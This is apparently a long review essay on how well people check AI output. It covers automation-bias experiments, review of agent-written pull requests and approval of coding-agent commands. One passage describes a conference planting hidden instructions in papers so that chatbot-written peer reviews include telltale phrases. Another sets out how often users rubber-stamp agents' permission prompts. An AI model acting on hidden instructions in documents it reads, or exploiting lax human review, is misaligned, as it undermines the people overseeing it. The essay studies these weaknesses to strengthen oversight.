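The trial's design cannot establish its conclusion that automation bias caused the loss, because every doctor had AI advice of some kind. Suppose a doctor would diagnose 62% of such cases correctly alone and 90% with good advice. Even if this doctor recognised and ignored all the bad advice, they would still score only 62% on the altered cases. A group working without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the loss came from following bad advice and how much from not having good advice.

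An older experiment with mammograms found a much larger drop. As *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The lack of good advice can hardly explain all of the drop, since even inexperienced radiologists would probably rate more than one in five mammograms correctly unaided.

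Radiologists resisted bad advice better in a recent experiment that used an AI system's own mistakes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others got advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses.

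When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time if they saw it with little explanation, and 30% of the time if they saw it with step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a list of five possible diagnoses, they gave GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it.

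This is plausible, but GPT-4 did not make the same mistakes in each format. It got four of the 20 cases wrong with step-by-step reasoning, while its first choice was wrong in seven when it gave a list. Radiologists may have got the extra cases wrong on their own too, and the researchers would still have counted a matching answer as following GPT-4's advice. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group and 9.7 points higher than the group with lists, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The safer conclusion is that radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses in two of the formats, which is among the better results in this literature.

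Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Warning reviewers to distrust the AI, which would probably have prevented errors in the mammogram experiment, would probably have caused them in this one.

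### When better AI means less effort

Both kinds of mistake appear in an experiment from 2022, before people commonly used chatbots at work. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick out job applicants with good mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

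Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to get recommendations that were nearly perfect, about 85% accurate or about 75% accurate, or to get none at all. The recruiters knew the quality of the recommendations they had. They judged 44 applications, of which the first 12 were practice with feedback and the last 32 counted. Each section of an application stayed hidden until the recruiter clicked on it, so the clicks show what information a recruiter had before deciding.

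Recruiters with the 75% system were more accurate than those with the 85% system. They spent longer on the applications, put in more effort and were less likely to select the candidate the AI recommended. So some of the recruiters with the 85% system had stopped checking the applications, whereas the programmers who missed a silent defect had mostly checked in the wrong place.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a small model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Examining an application guarantees a correct decision but takes effort, which reduces the value by C, so examining is worth 1 − C. Following the AI is worth the probability that the AI is right. Suppose that C is 0.10 and that the AI is equally reliable on every application. If the AI is right 75% of the time, examining is worth 0.90 and following is worth 0.75, so the recruiter examines every application and gets them all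 right. If the AI is right 92% of the time, following is worth 0.92, so the recruiter examines none and gets 8% wrong. The recruiter is slightly better off with the better AI (0.92 instead of 0.90), but the employer gets worse decisions.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that effort guarantees the right answer, which clearly wasn't true of the programmers' extra checks. If effort catches only 40% of the AI's errors, then a 75% system with a hard-working reviewer gets 85% of the decisions right, which is worse than a 92% system with nobody checking. A less accurate AI can therefore lead to better decisions only when the reviewer is able to correct enough of its errors. This fits another finding, that the weaker system's advantage came from experienced recruiters. With the nearly perfect system, they did worse than inexperienced recruiters because they relied on their own judgement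 where they should have followed the AI.

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* says Dell'Acqua isn't recommending that employers use worse AI. Employers would have even less reason to do so with current systems, because deliberately weakening a model would mean introducing many errors and hoping people catch them.

People who put less effort into checking an AI's output don't necessarily defer to it more. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but still gave its predictions too little weight. Someone can examine a claim less carefully because the AI seems sure, and then trust their own hasty impression over the AI's answer. A researcher who knew only how long that person spent might wrongly infer that they had followed the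 AI.

### Editing messages to patients

Doctors who get AI-drafted replies to patients' messages are better placed to catch errors than most of these participants, since they know their field and often the patient. Evidence from live use suggests that many read the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies from primary care. Doctors with access to GPT-4 drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. They kept the pleasantries but made substantive edits. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in pilot programmes generally, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before being sent.

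This is some of the strongest evidence against the idea that reviewers approve everything. But the doctors may have spent longer reading only because they had a draft to read as well as the patient's message. Editing a draft also doesn't show that the doctor found the dangerous part. In an earlier study, Mass General Brigham researchers judged 58% of GPT-4's drafts acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if left unedited. At those rates, about 42 of every 100 drafts need some change, including seven that could harm a patient. A doctor could edit and improve the other 35 and still send all seven unsafe ones. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to plant unsafe advice in the drafts and check how much of it remains in the doctors' replies.

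### Not looking, looking wrongly and deferring

These experiments found three ways an error can survive review, each supported by a different kind of evidence. Dell'Acqua's click and timing data show that recruiters looked less when they had a better system. The programmers' tests and messages show that most of the defects they missed got past checks aimed at something else. Only the teachers' experiment isolates deference to an AI as such, because the work was identical and only the name of the grader changed.

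The error was also unusually easy for the teachers to find, because they could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers and doubling the result. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier research that found people trust automation more when its output is harder to verify. If so, deference should be worse in ordinary grading, where teachers aren't told which answers are correct. Goulas and colleagues are less sure, since ambiguity might also lead teachers to rely on their own judgement.

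Deference could also explain the results of the medical experiments, but some doctors who gave the AI's wrong diagnosis may never have had the correct one. Asking doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the advice would show which happened. If a doctor changed a correct diagnosis to match the AI's, the advice caused the error. If the doctor's first diagnosis was already the same as the AI's, better training in radiology would help more than a warning about automation bias.

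The five programmers' tasks in which people saw the evidence and missed its meaning are just as hard to classify. Someone who saw a balance of 50 that should have been zero may have misunderstood how refunds work or assumed that the agent knew better. The experimenters could show another group the same output and say that a junior colleague wrote the code. If that group spotted the error more often, the first group had probably deferred to the agent. If both groups missed it equally often, they probably didn't know the right balance.

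None of these studies gives a detection rate that an employer could simply adopt. Errors were far more common than most reviewers would see with a good system: half of the assertions were wrong, as were 12 of 40 mammogram suggestions and a quarter of the recommendations from the weaker recruiting system. If people miss a larger share of rare errors, as they did with the tools in the luggage searches, these experiments make reviewers look better than they would be at work. The low stakes would have the opposite effect. One programmer admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and a doctor who misdiagnoses a written case doesn't harm a patient.

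## Scrutiny in everyday review work

The people in those experiments knew they were taking part in a study. When a developer reviews an agent's pull request at work, there is usually no experimenter watching and nobody has planted an error in the code, so researchers have to rely on records of who approved what, how long it took and what they wrote. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, makes these records public, so much of the evidence on everyday review is about code.

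In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked whether reviewers become more lenient towards agents' code as they see more of it. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI Codex submitted to fairly popular projects. They studied the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and who wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. In each review, reviewers could approve the change, request changes or only comment.

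| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments, which are attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The median time between when a pull request was opened and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the later half.

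The 14.5-point rise in approvals is the difference between the first and last tenths of reviews. Between the earlier and later halves of people's records, approvals rose by only 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change. The smaller figure is safer because Yu and colleagues don't make clear whether they divided each person's reviews into tenths or pooled everyone's. If they pooled them, the last tenth would contain only the busiest reviewers, who may have approved more from the start.

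These are also shares of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on an agent's change and then approves it, one review in three is an approval. If the reviewer comments only once before approving a later change, the approval rate rises from 33% to 50%, although the reviewer approved both changes. Some of the reported rise could therefore come from shorter discussions.

### Trust, backlog or habit

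Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code is usually good, which would justify their trust. They may be approving changes to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated, looking less closely because so many earlier approvals had no bad consequences.

The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because of the change in inline comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review than before, while those whose rate hardly changed left about as many. The researchers argue that if reviewers had only come to trust the agents more, they would have approved more but inspected the code just as closely.

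I̶t̶ is doubtful that comments can settle this.

Reviewers comment mostly when they object to something, so even a reviewer who reads every line will write fewer comments when the code is better. Approvals probably carry fewer comments than requests for changes, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers paid as much attention as before. Justified trust can also be a reason to inspect less, because a check is less useful when an error is less likely.

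Time to review starts when the agent opens the pull request, so a change that waits overnight and then gets a ten-second glance counts as taking many hours. The longer time to review therefore doesn't mean that reviewers read more slowly. It is consistent with a growing backlog, but Yu and colleagues found almost no relation between how long a pull request had waited and whether the reviewer approved it.

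The researchers also tested simpler explanations, such as steady improvement in agents' code, which would have made approvals rise with the date regardless of how many reviews a person had done. They fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, using both date and experience as predictors. Approval rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers and with the date for 46%, which suggests that experience mattered more. However, date and experience always increase together for any one person, and half of the 400 reviewers had written about 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two.

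The median size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so shorter changes don't explain why reviewers approved more. But changes of the same size can still be simpler or better written.

The most informative control is 11,415 reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8%. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about ten points higher. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient towards everyone. But improvements in the agents could also explain this pattern, and all four main agents received updates during 2025. The drop for human code is unexplained. Perhaps developers had begun to give the easy changes to agents and keep the difficult ones.

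Among people who reviewed work from more than one agent, approvals rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, between 8.7 and 9.8 points. Yu and colleagues infer that the reviewers had changed, since the agents were unlikely to have improved equally, but the samples are too small to support a firm conclusion. The rise for Codex was 9.4 points in this group and only 1.8 points among all of its repeat reviewers.

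The main gap, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they had no measure of code quality over time. More approvals and fewer comments were appropriate if the agents were making fewer mistakes by the summer, but if they were making as many as before, reviewers were probably letting more of them through. Counting the bugs that developers later traced to early and late approvals would help show which happened, although it would miss defects that nobody found.

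### Pull requests without comments

Yu and colleagues studied human-written reviews, but many agent-written pull requests have none. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the same collection and found no recorded review for 20,621 (61%). Only AI agents had reviewed another 7,625 (23%). People took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (16%), usually alongside an agent.

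The 16% is less alarming next to the figures for human code. Duma and colleagues also compared the two kinds of pull request within projects that had both:

| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 2,781 (29%) | 1,924 (35%) |
| Reviewed only by AI | 3,939 (41%) | 1,932 (35%) |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 2,896 (30%) | 1,718 (31%) |
| Total | 9,616 | 5,574 |

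People took part about equally often on agents' and humans' pull requests. On agents' pull requests, 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on humans' pull requests. Nearly all the other comments counted as human review, a category that includes "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

A missing comment doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code. A developer can read every line, find nothing wrong and merge the change without writing anything. They may also read the code somewhere other than the pull request. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), the median Codex pull request was merged or closed 0.02 hours (72 seconds) after it was opened. Nobody can properly review six changed files in that time. The person who set the task may have read them first in the agent's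 own window, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

Duma and colleagues may also have missed some written reviews. They counted 39,122 comments, exactly the number that Watanabe and colleagues report for one of the collection's three feedback tables. The other two contain formal reviews and comments on lines of code. Using all three, Watanabe and colleagues found feedback on 7,408 of the same 33,596 pull requests (22%) after excluding bots and 13,781 records without text. Some of those records were presumably approvals given without comment.

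Even with the higher count, most agent-written code was merged without written feedback from a person. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that 71.5% of these pull requests, or about 24,000, were merged. If all 7,408 with human feedback were among them, about 16,600, or 69% of the merged ones, would still have none. People may have read many of these, but the records don't show how many.

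### Who counts as the reviewer?

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap between human and AI-assisted code. Among merged pull requests that people had opened after working with an AI agent, 79.0% had no comment or review from anyone except the author and bots. The figure was 19.8% for pull requests that people had written without an agent, but under 2% (83 of 4,751) for those that the agent had opened from its own account.

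Some of this difference comes from how the researchers count feedback. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to the web shop, reads the result and comments on the pull request to ask for a correction. The comment counts as outside feedback if the agent opened the pull request, but not if the developer did, because the developer is then commenting on their own pull request.

Gao and colleagues also report that people with no earlier code in a project got the least feedback. Of their 13,618 merged AI-assisted pull requests, 11,817 (87%) received no feedback from another person. Projects probably don't trust newcomers more than their own members, and the researchers suggest that these were mostly easy tasks. They also didn't link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some apparent newcomers may have been established developers.

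Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, show how much depends on who counts as the author. They collected the pull requests of 2,860 projects and averaged the results across projects:

| People who reviewed the merged change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
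| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent counts only as a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the figure for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%.

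Treating the agent as a tool seems better for catching errors. The person who ran it can notice where the code departs from their instructions, but will have trouble noticing a mistake in the instructions themselves. If a developer tells the agent to charge sales tax on the price before a discount, the code will look right to that developer, but a colleague might ask why the discount doesn't reduce the tax.

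### More reviews, but perhaps thinner ones

Agarwal and colleagues also found a trend that seems to contradict habituation. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written changes. The median time to merge an agent's change rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, still shorter than the roughly eight hours for human-written changes.

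The researchers describe this as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found, but both results could be right. A project can start requiring review of every change an agent makes, which raises the share of changes reviewed, while its reviewers look less closely at each one. The two studies also cover mostly different months, since Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025.

The share of code changes that get a review can hold steady while reviewers comment less. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by another person, both in early 2024 and two years later. Over the same period, comments per line fell for code with and without signs of AI use, so the fall isn't specific to agents' work, although the code without such signs probably included some undetected AI-written code. Some people in AI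 companies are open about reading less. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

Projects seem to skip review more often for some kinds of changes than others. Among projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Developers may reasonably consider a test less risky than a change to the product. But reviewers rely on those tests when they check later changes, so an unreviewed faulty test could make a defect easier to miss.

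Reviewers can also be stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agwents' and humans' pull requests that the same maintainers handled in five projects. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. With that approval, about 95% of each kind were merged. Without it, 61% of the human pull requests were merged, mostly by their own authors, but only 12% of the agents' were. In one project, an agent proposed deleting two lines to make the program faster, and the change stalled. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and a colleague approved the change within seven minutes.

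This means that approval is more than a formality for some agents, at least in these five projects. It doesn't rule out habituation, because a reviewer can start out strict and relax later.

Longer discussions are weaker evidence of scrutiny. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when people reviewed code, conversations about AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds than those about human-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so the difference is about a fifth of a round. Some of the difference comes from agents replying to the reviewer, which lengthens the conversation without anyone reading the code more closely.

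### Approving an agent's commands

Companies that make coding agents can also track how users answer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%.

A high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. If two commands in a hundred are dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves the other 98. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This may be because a plan is easier to judge than a command like "python3 setup.py", or because users prefer another approach.

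In an Anthropic experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is better evidence of habituation than the pull requests, because an improvement in the agent can't explain why people accept an obviously dangerous command. But each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. And Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which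 blocked 89% of the same commands.

Many users have stopped answering some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts users still see.

People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

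Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions would also rise if people had no prompts left to reject. Some interruptions also aren't corrections. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, and 32% of interruptions added missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late. A prompt appears before the agent deletes a file, but a user who is only watching may not notice until afterwards.

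The most experienced users in these figures are also unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. From the start, these users may have been more willing than most people to let an agent run.

### Handing the review to a chatbot

Some reviewers go further than approving without much thought and have a chatbot do the review. They most resemble the students who pasted in an essay, because they submit a judgement they may not have formed themselves.

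Some paid online workers were using language models to do their tasks soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small, the estimate is more than three years old, and the workers were writing summaries rather than judging answers.

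It is harder to tell whether people who rate answers for AI training do the same. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a click, so there is no text for a detector to examine. Expert raters sometimes reveal it in their comments. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers, including reviews by AI systems. One scientist wrote, "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code", and at least one of the criticisms checked this way came from another Claude model. Using an agent to run a paper's code may be a better check than reading the code, but two related models could make the same mistake. We can't tell from one scientist's comment how common this is.

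*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Since people usually write the work under review, this estimate shows how often reviewers hand their task to AI, not how well they check AI outputs.

The researchers estimated the share of AI-written sentences across all the new reviews, without identifying individual reviews as AI-written. They compared how often words appeared in reviews known to be human, in reviews they had generated with AI, and in the new reviews. Suppose "commendable" appears in 2 of every 1,000 human sentences, 42 of every 1,000 AI sentences and 6 of every 1,000 new ones. About 10% of the new sentences would be AI-written, because (6 − 2) / (42 − 2) = 0.10. The actual method combines many words,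 but it still depends on the generated reviews resembling those that reviewers get from their own prompts.

A later estimate is higher. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, as fully AI-generated. This method judges each review separately, so its accuracy depends on how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI text. The estimate also can't show whether reviewers read the papers. A reviewer could read a paper closely, list objections in their first language and have a chatbot write them up in English.

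The organisers of another machine-learning conference, ICML, found more direct evidence in 2026. They hid instructions in the papers for chatbots to include particular phrases in their reviews. A review with those phrases showed that the reviewer had given the paper itself to a chatbot. They caught about 500 reviewers who had agreed not to use a chatbot, and those reviewers' reviews made up about 1% of the total. That is a minimum, because it excludes reviewers who had not made that agreement and misses anyone who noticed the instructions or whose chatbot ignored them.

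Liang and colleagues found more AI-written text in reviews that arrived shortly before the deadline. This may be because reviewers who put off the work are more inclined to use a chatbot, but the pattern also resembles that of the students who copied quiz answers near a deadline.

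## Measuring engagement from interaction logs

GitHub's public records show who approved a pull request and when, but not whether that person had the code on screen. An organisation with its own review tool can also log what each reviewer opened, scrolled to, tested and changed, and look for patterns that go with missed errors.

### What to record

For an AI-drafted letter, the tool would store the time it displayed the draft and the time of each action the reviewer then took: scrolling, opening the contract, typing, deleting, pasting, asking the AI a question, and approving or rejecting. For code, it would also store each test and its inputs. The tool also needs to record which part of the output was on screen and whether the reviewer had switched to another window. A keystroke log like the one Jelson and colleagues used for essays isn't enough, because reviewers often type nothing. The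 tool should also keep the exact version the reviewer saw, or nobody can tell later whether an error was in it.

Several measures follow from these events, and each has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Measure | What it can show | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time, from display to first action | The reviewer acted before reading much | They had read the output elsewhere, or recognised a routine case |
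| Share of the output opened | Some parts never appeared on screen | The rest was standard text they know well |
| Tests run | Whether they looked for evidence beyond the output | Reading the code was enough, or they tested it on another machine |
| Sources opened | They approved a date without opening the contract | They remembered the date, or had the contract on paper |
| Edits kept in the final version | They found something to change | With no edits, the output may simply have been good |
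| Acceptance rate | They have begun to approve more | The system has improved, or its cases have become easier |
| Runs of approvals | They may be approving by reflex | There was nothing to reject, or they saved up the easy cases |

Whether a run of 50 approvals suggests shallow review depends on how often the system produces outputs that should be rejected. If a careful reviewer would reject 2% of the outputs, there is a 36% chance that 50 in a row contain nothing to reject. If a careful reviewer would reject 10%, the chance is only about 0.5%.

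Counting activity can also overstate how well someone checked. If one programmer tests the club's refund code with a cancelled charge and another tests it with a refund, each has run one test, but only the second could find the defect. The tool therefore has to store the test inputs. Edits are no better a measure, because both essay ratios are zero for someone who reads a good text closely and changes nothing.

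### A floor for reading time

The time someone takes to approve an AI output is easy to log, and if it is much shorter than the time needed to read the output, we can be fairly confident they didn't read it all. Suppose an AI system writes a 1,200-word report on a benefits claim. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult reading English prose, the report takes five minutes to read. A caseworker who approves it after 30 seconds has had time to read 120 words, a tenth of the report. Even at twice that speed, they could have read only a fifth.

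Five minutes is the minimum time for a full reading. A caseworker who approves much faster can't have read everything between display and approval, but taking six minutes doesn't prove that they read anything, because they may have been on the phone. The minimum applies to the whole time from display to approval, not to dwell time, which ends at the first action. Someone who fixes a comma after five seconds and then reads for another five minutes has a dwell time of five seconds.

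A caseworker may not need to read every word. If 900 of the 1,200 words are standard paragraphs, the 300 new ones take 75 seconds to read, and a caseworker can read 40% of them in 30 seconds. A minimum reading time is fairer if it is based on the words that could be wrong and set before anyone looks at the recorded times. For code, word count is a poor guide because a one-line change may require the reviewer to read three other files.

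### Rapid guessing in tests

Educational testers have a similar problem with tests that don't affect anyone's grades. Some students click through them, and their answers distort the results. A *rapid guess* is an answer given too quickly for the student to have considered the question. Testers choose a time threshold for each question, count any answer at or below it as a rapid guess, and calculate the student's *response time effort*, the share of answers that took longer. A student who makes rapid guesses on six of 30 questions has a response time effort of 0.80.

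The thresholds can be simple. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) used five seconds for every question. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* used 10% of the average time for the question, capped at ten seconds. A threshold based on the average would be risky to use for reviewers because it falls when everyone hurries. If a team averages 40 seconds on reports that take five minutes to read, a 10% threshold would be four seconds, and nearly everyone would pass.

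Another method uses accuracy. Blind guesses at a question with four options are right about a quarter of the time, so testers look for the response time at which accuracy rises above that level. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, compared five methods on simulated answers. The most robust method treated the response times as a mixture of two overlapping groups, guesses and considered answers. They recommend trying a mixture method first and using the accuracy method if the mixture method fails. No threshold separates the two groups cleanly. In an earlier study of a vocabulary test, methods misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of the answers. Most methods mistake guesses for considered answers more often than the reverse.

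The accuracy method has to be changed for reviewers. If an AI system is 98% reliable, someone who approves everything unread makes the right decision 98% of the time, so even the fastest approvals will look accurate. A better test is whether the reviewer rejects a larger share of bad outputs than of good ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects 3% of good outputs and 3% of bad ones when they decide within 20 seconds, but 5% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones when they take longer than 90 seconds. Their fast decisions do not distinguish good outputs from bad. The organisation can only run this test if it knows which outputs were bad.

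Some careless work is also slow. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* notes that disengaged people may answer slowly, skip questions or write perfunctory answers. A reviewer who watches a video with a report open on the screen would easily pass a minimum time threshold.

### Gaming the system in tutoring software

Researchers who study tutoring software look at sequences of actions as well as speed. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) describes students "gaming the system", which means getting right answers by exploiting the software's feedback and help instead of thinking about the material. A student might click through the hints until one gives the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until the software accepts one.

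Observers watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, for 20 seconds at a time during mathematics lessons. Gaming took up only 3% of the time, but 24% of the students did it at least once. Students who gamed more did worse on a test afterwards (a correlation of −0.38). Chatting about other things took up 11% of the time and had a weaker relationship with test scores (−0.19), which was not statistically significant. The eight students who gamed most all knew little at the start, which may explain some of their low scores. They averaged 44% on the final test, compared with 68% for students who started just as low and never gamed, but with so few students this difference could be chance.

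Researchers have since built programs that detect gaming from logs, often by training them on human-labelled examples. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) divided the logs of ten chemistry learners into 117 clips of eight actions each, and human coders labelled 39 of the clips as gaming. The students had been thinking aloud, so the researchers could compare their clicks with what they said. While gaming, students often talked longer and were more likely to notice errors, but they planned less. Ten students is a small sample, but the result suggests that a pattern of clicks doesn't prove someone has stopped thinking.

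The closest equivalent in code review is pasting each error message back to the agent until the program runs, as some of Lin and colleagues' students did. A detector could look for several such requests in a row without the person opening the code. It might find careless reviewers whom a time threshold would miss because they stay active throughout. But it would also flag someone who sensibly lets the agent fix a trivial formatting error.

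The software may cause much of the gaming. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which interface features, such as poorly designed toolbars and abstract hints, explained up to 56% of the variance in gaming, more than five times as much as students' traits did. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* adds that gaming was more frequent in abstract or ambiguous lessons. If the same is true of review, an employer whose whole team approves too quickly should look at the approval screen before blaming the team.

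Detectors may be most useful to companies that collect ratings for AI training. *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) describes gaming as "poisoning" the data used to model what students know. Careless ratings could similarly harm a language model. A company could give suspicious ratings less weight without proving that any particular rater was careless.

### Wrong suggestions in a code editor

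In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) combined a detailed log with planted errors. Their tool, Clover, is a code editor extension that suggests the next line of code when a student pauses. The student can press Tab to accept the suggestion. Some suggestions, which the researchers call *attention checks*, were deliberately wrong for what the student was trying to do. For example, a student who needed "count++", which adds one to a counter, might see "count--", which subtracts one.

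The analysis covered 55 students in an introductory programming course at Temple University. They had an hour for a standard exercise and didn't know about the checks in advance. Clover recorded what each student did with every suggestion.

| Response to a suggestion | Average per student |
|---|---|
| Accepted it with Tab and left it alone | 17.1 |
| Typed it out by hand | 1.3 |
| Accepted it with Tab, then edited it immediately | 17.7 |
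| Accepted it with Tab, then deleted it immediately | 0.6 |
| Ignored it | 36.3 |

The *acceptance rate* is the share of suggestions in the first two rows, and the *Tab acceptance rate* is the share in the first row. Students failed a check if they accepted the wrong line in either of these ways. Dwell time ran from when a suggestion appeared until the student's next action of any kind.

Students with a higher Tab acceptance rate failed far more of the checks (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the students in the same order). Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, so pressing Tab is a weaker warning sign than the figure suggests. Accepting a planted line with Tab and leaving it unchanged counts as a failed check, so a student who does this with every suggestion gets the highest possible score on both measures. We would expect this result if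 students differed only in how readily they accept suggestions and were all equally good at telling right lines from wrong ones.

Passing a check is also weak evidence of attention, because a student who ignores every suggestion passes all the checks without reading anything. Comparing each student's acceptance rates for planted and ordinary suggestions would be more informative. A student who accepts 60% of the ordinary suggestions and 10% of the planted ones is reading them, while one who accepts 30% of each may not be, despite having the lower acceptance rate.

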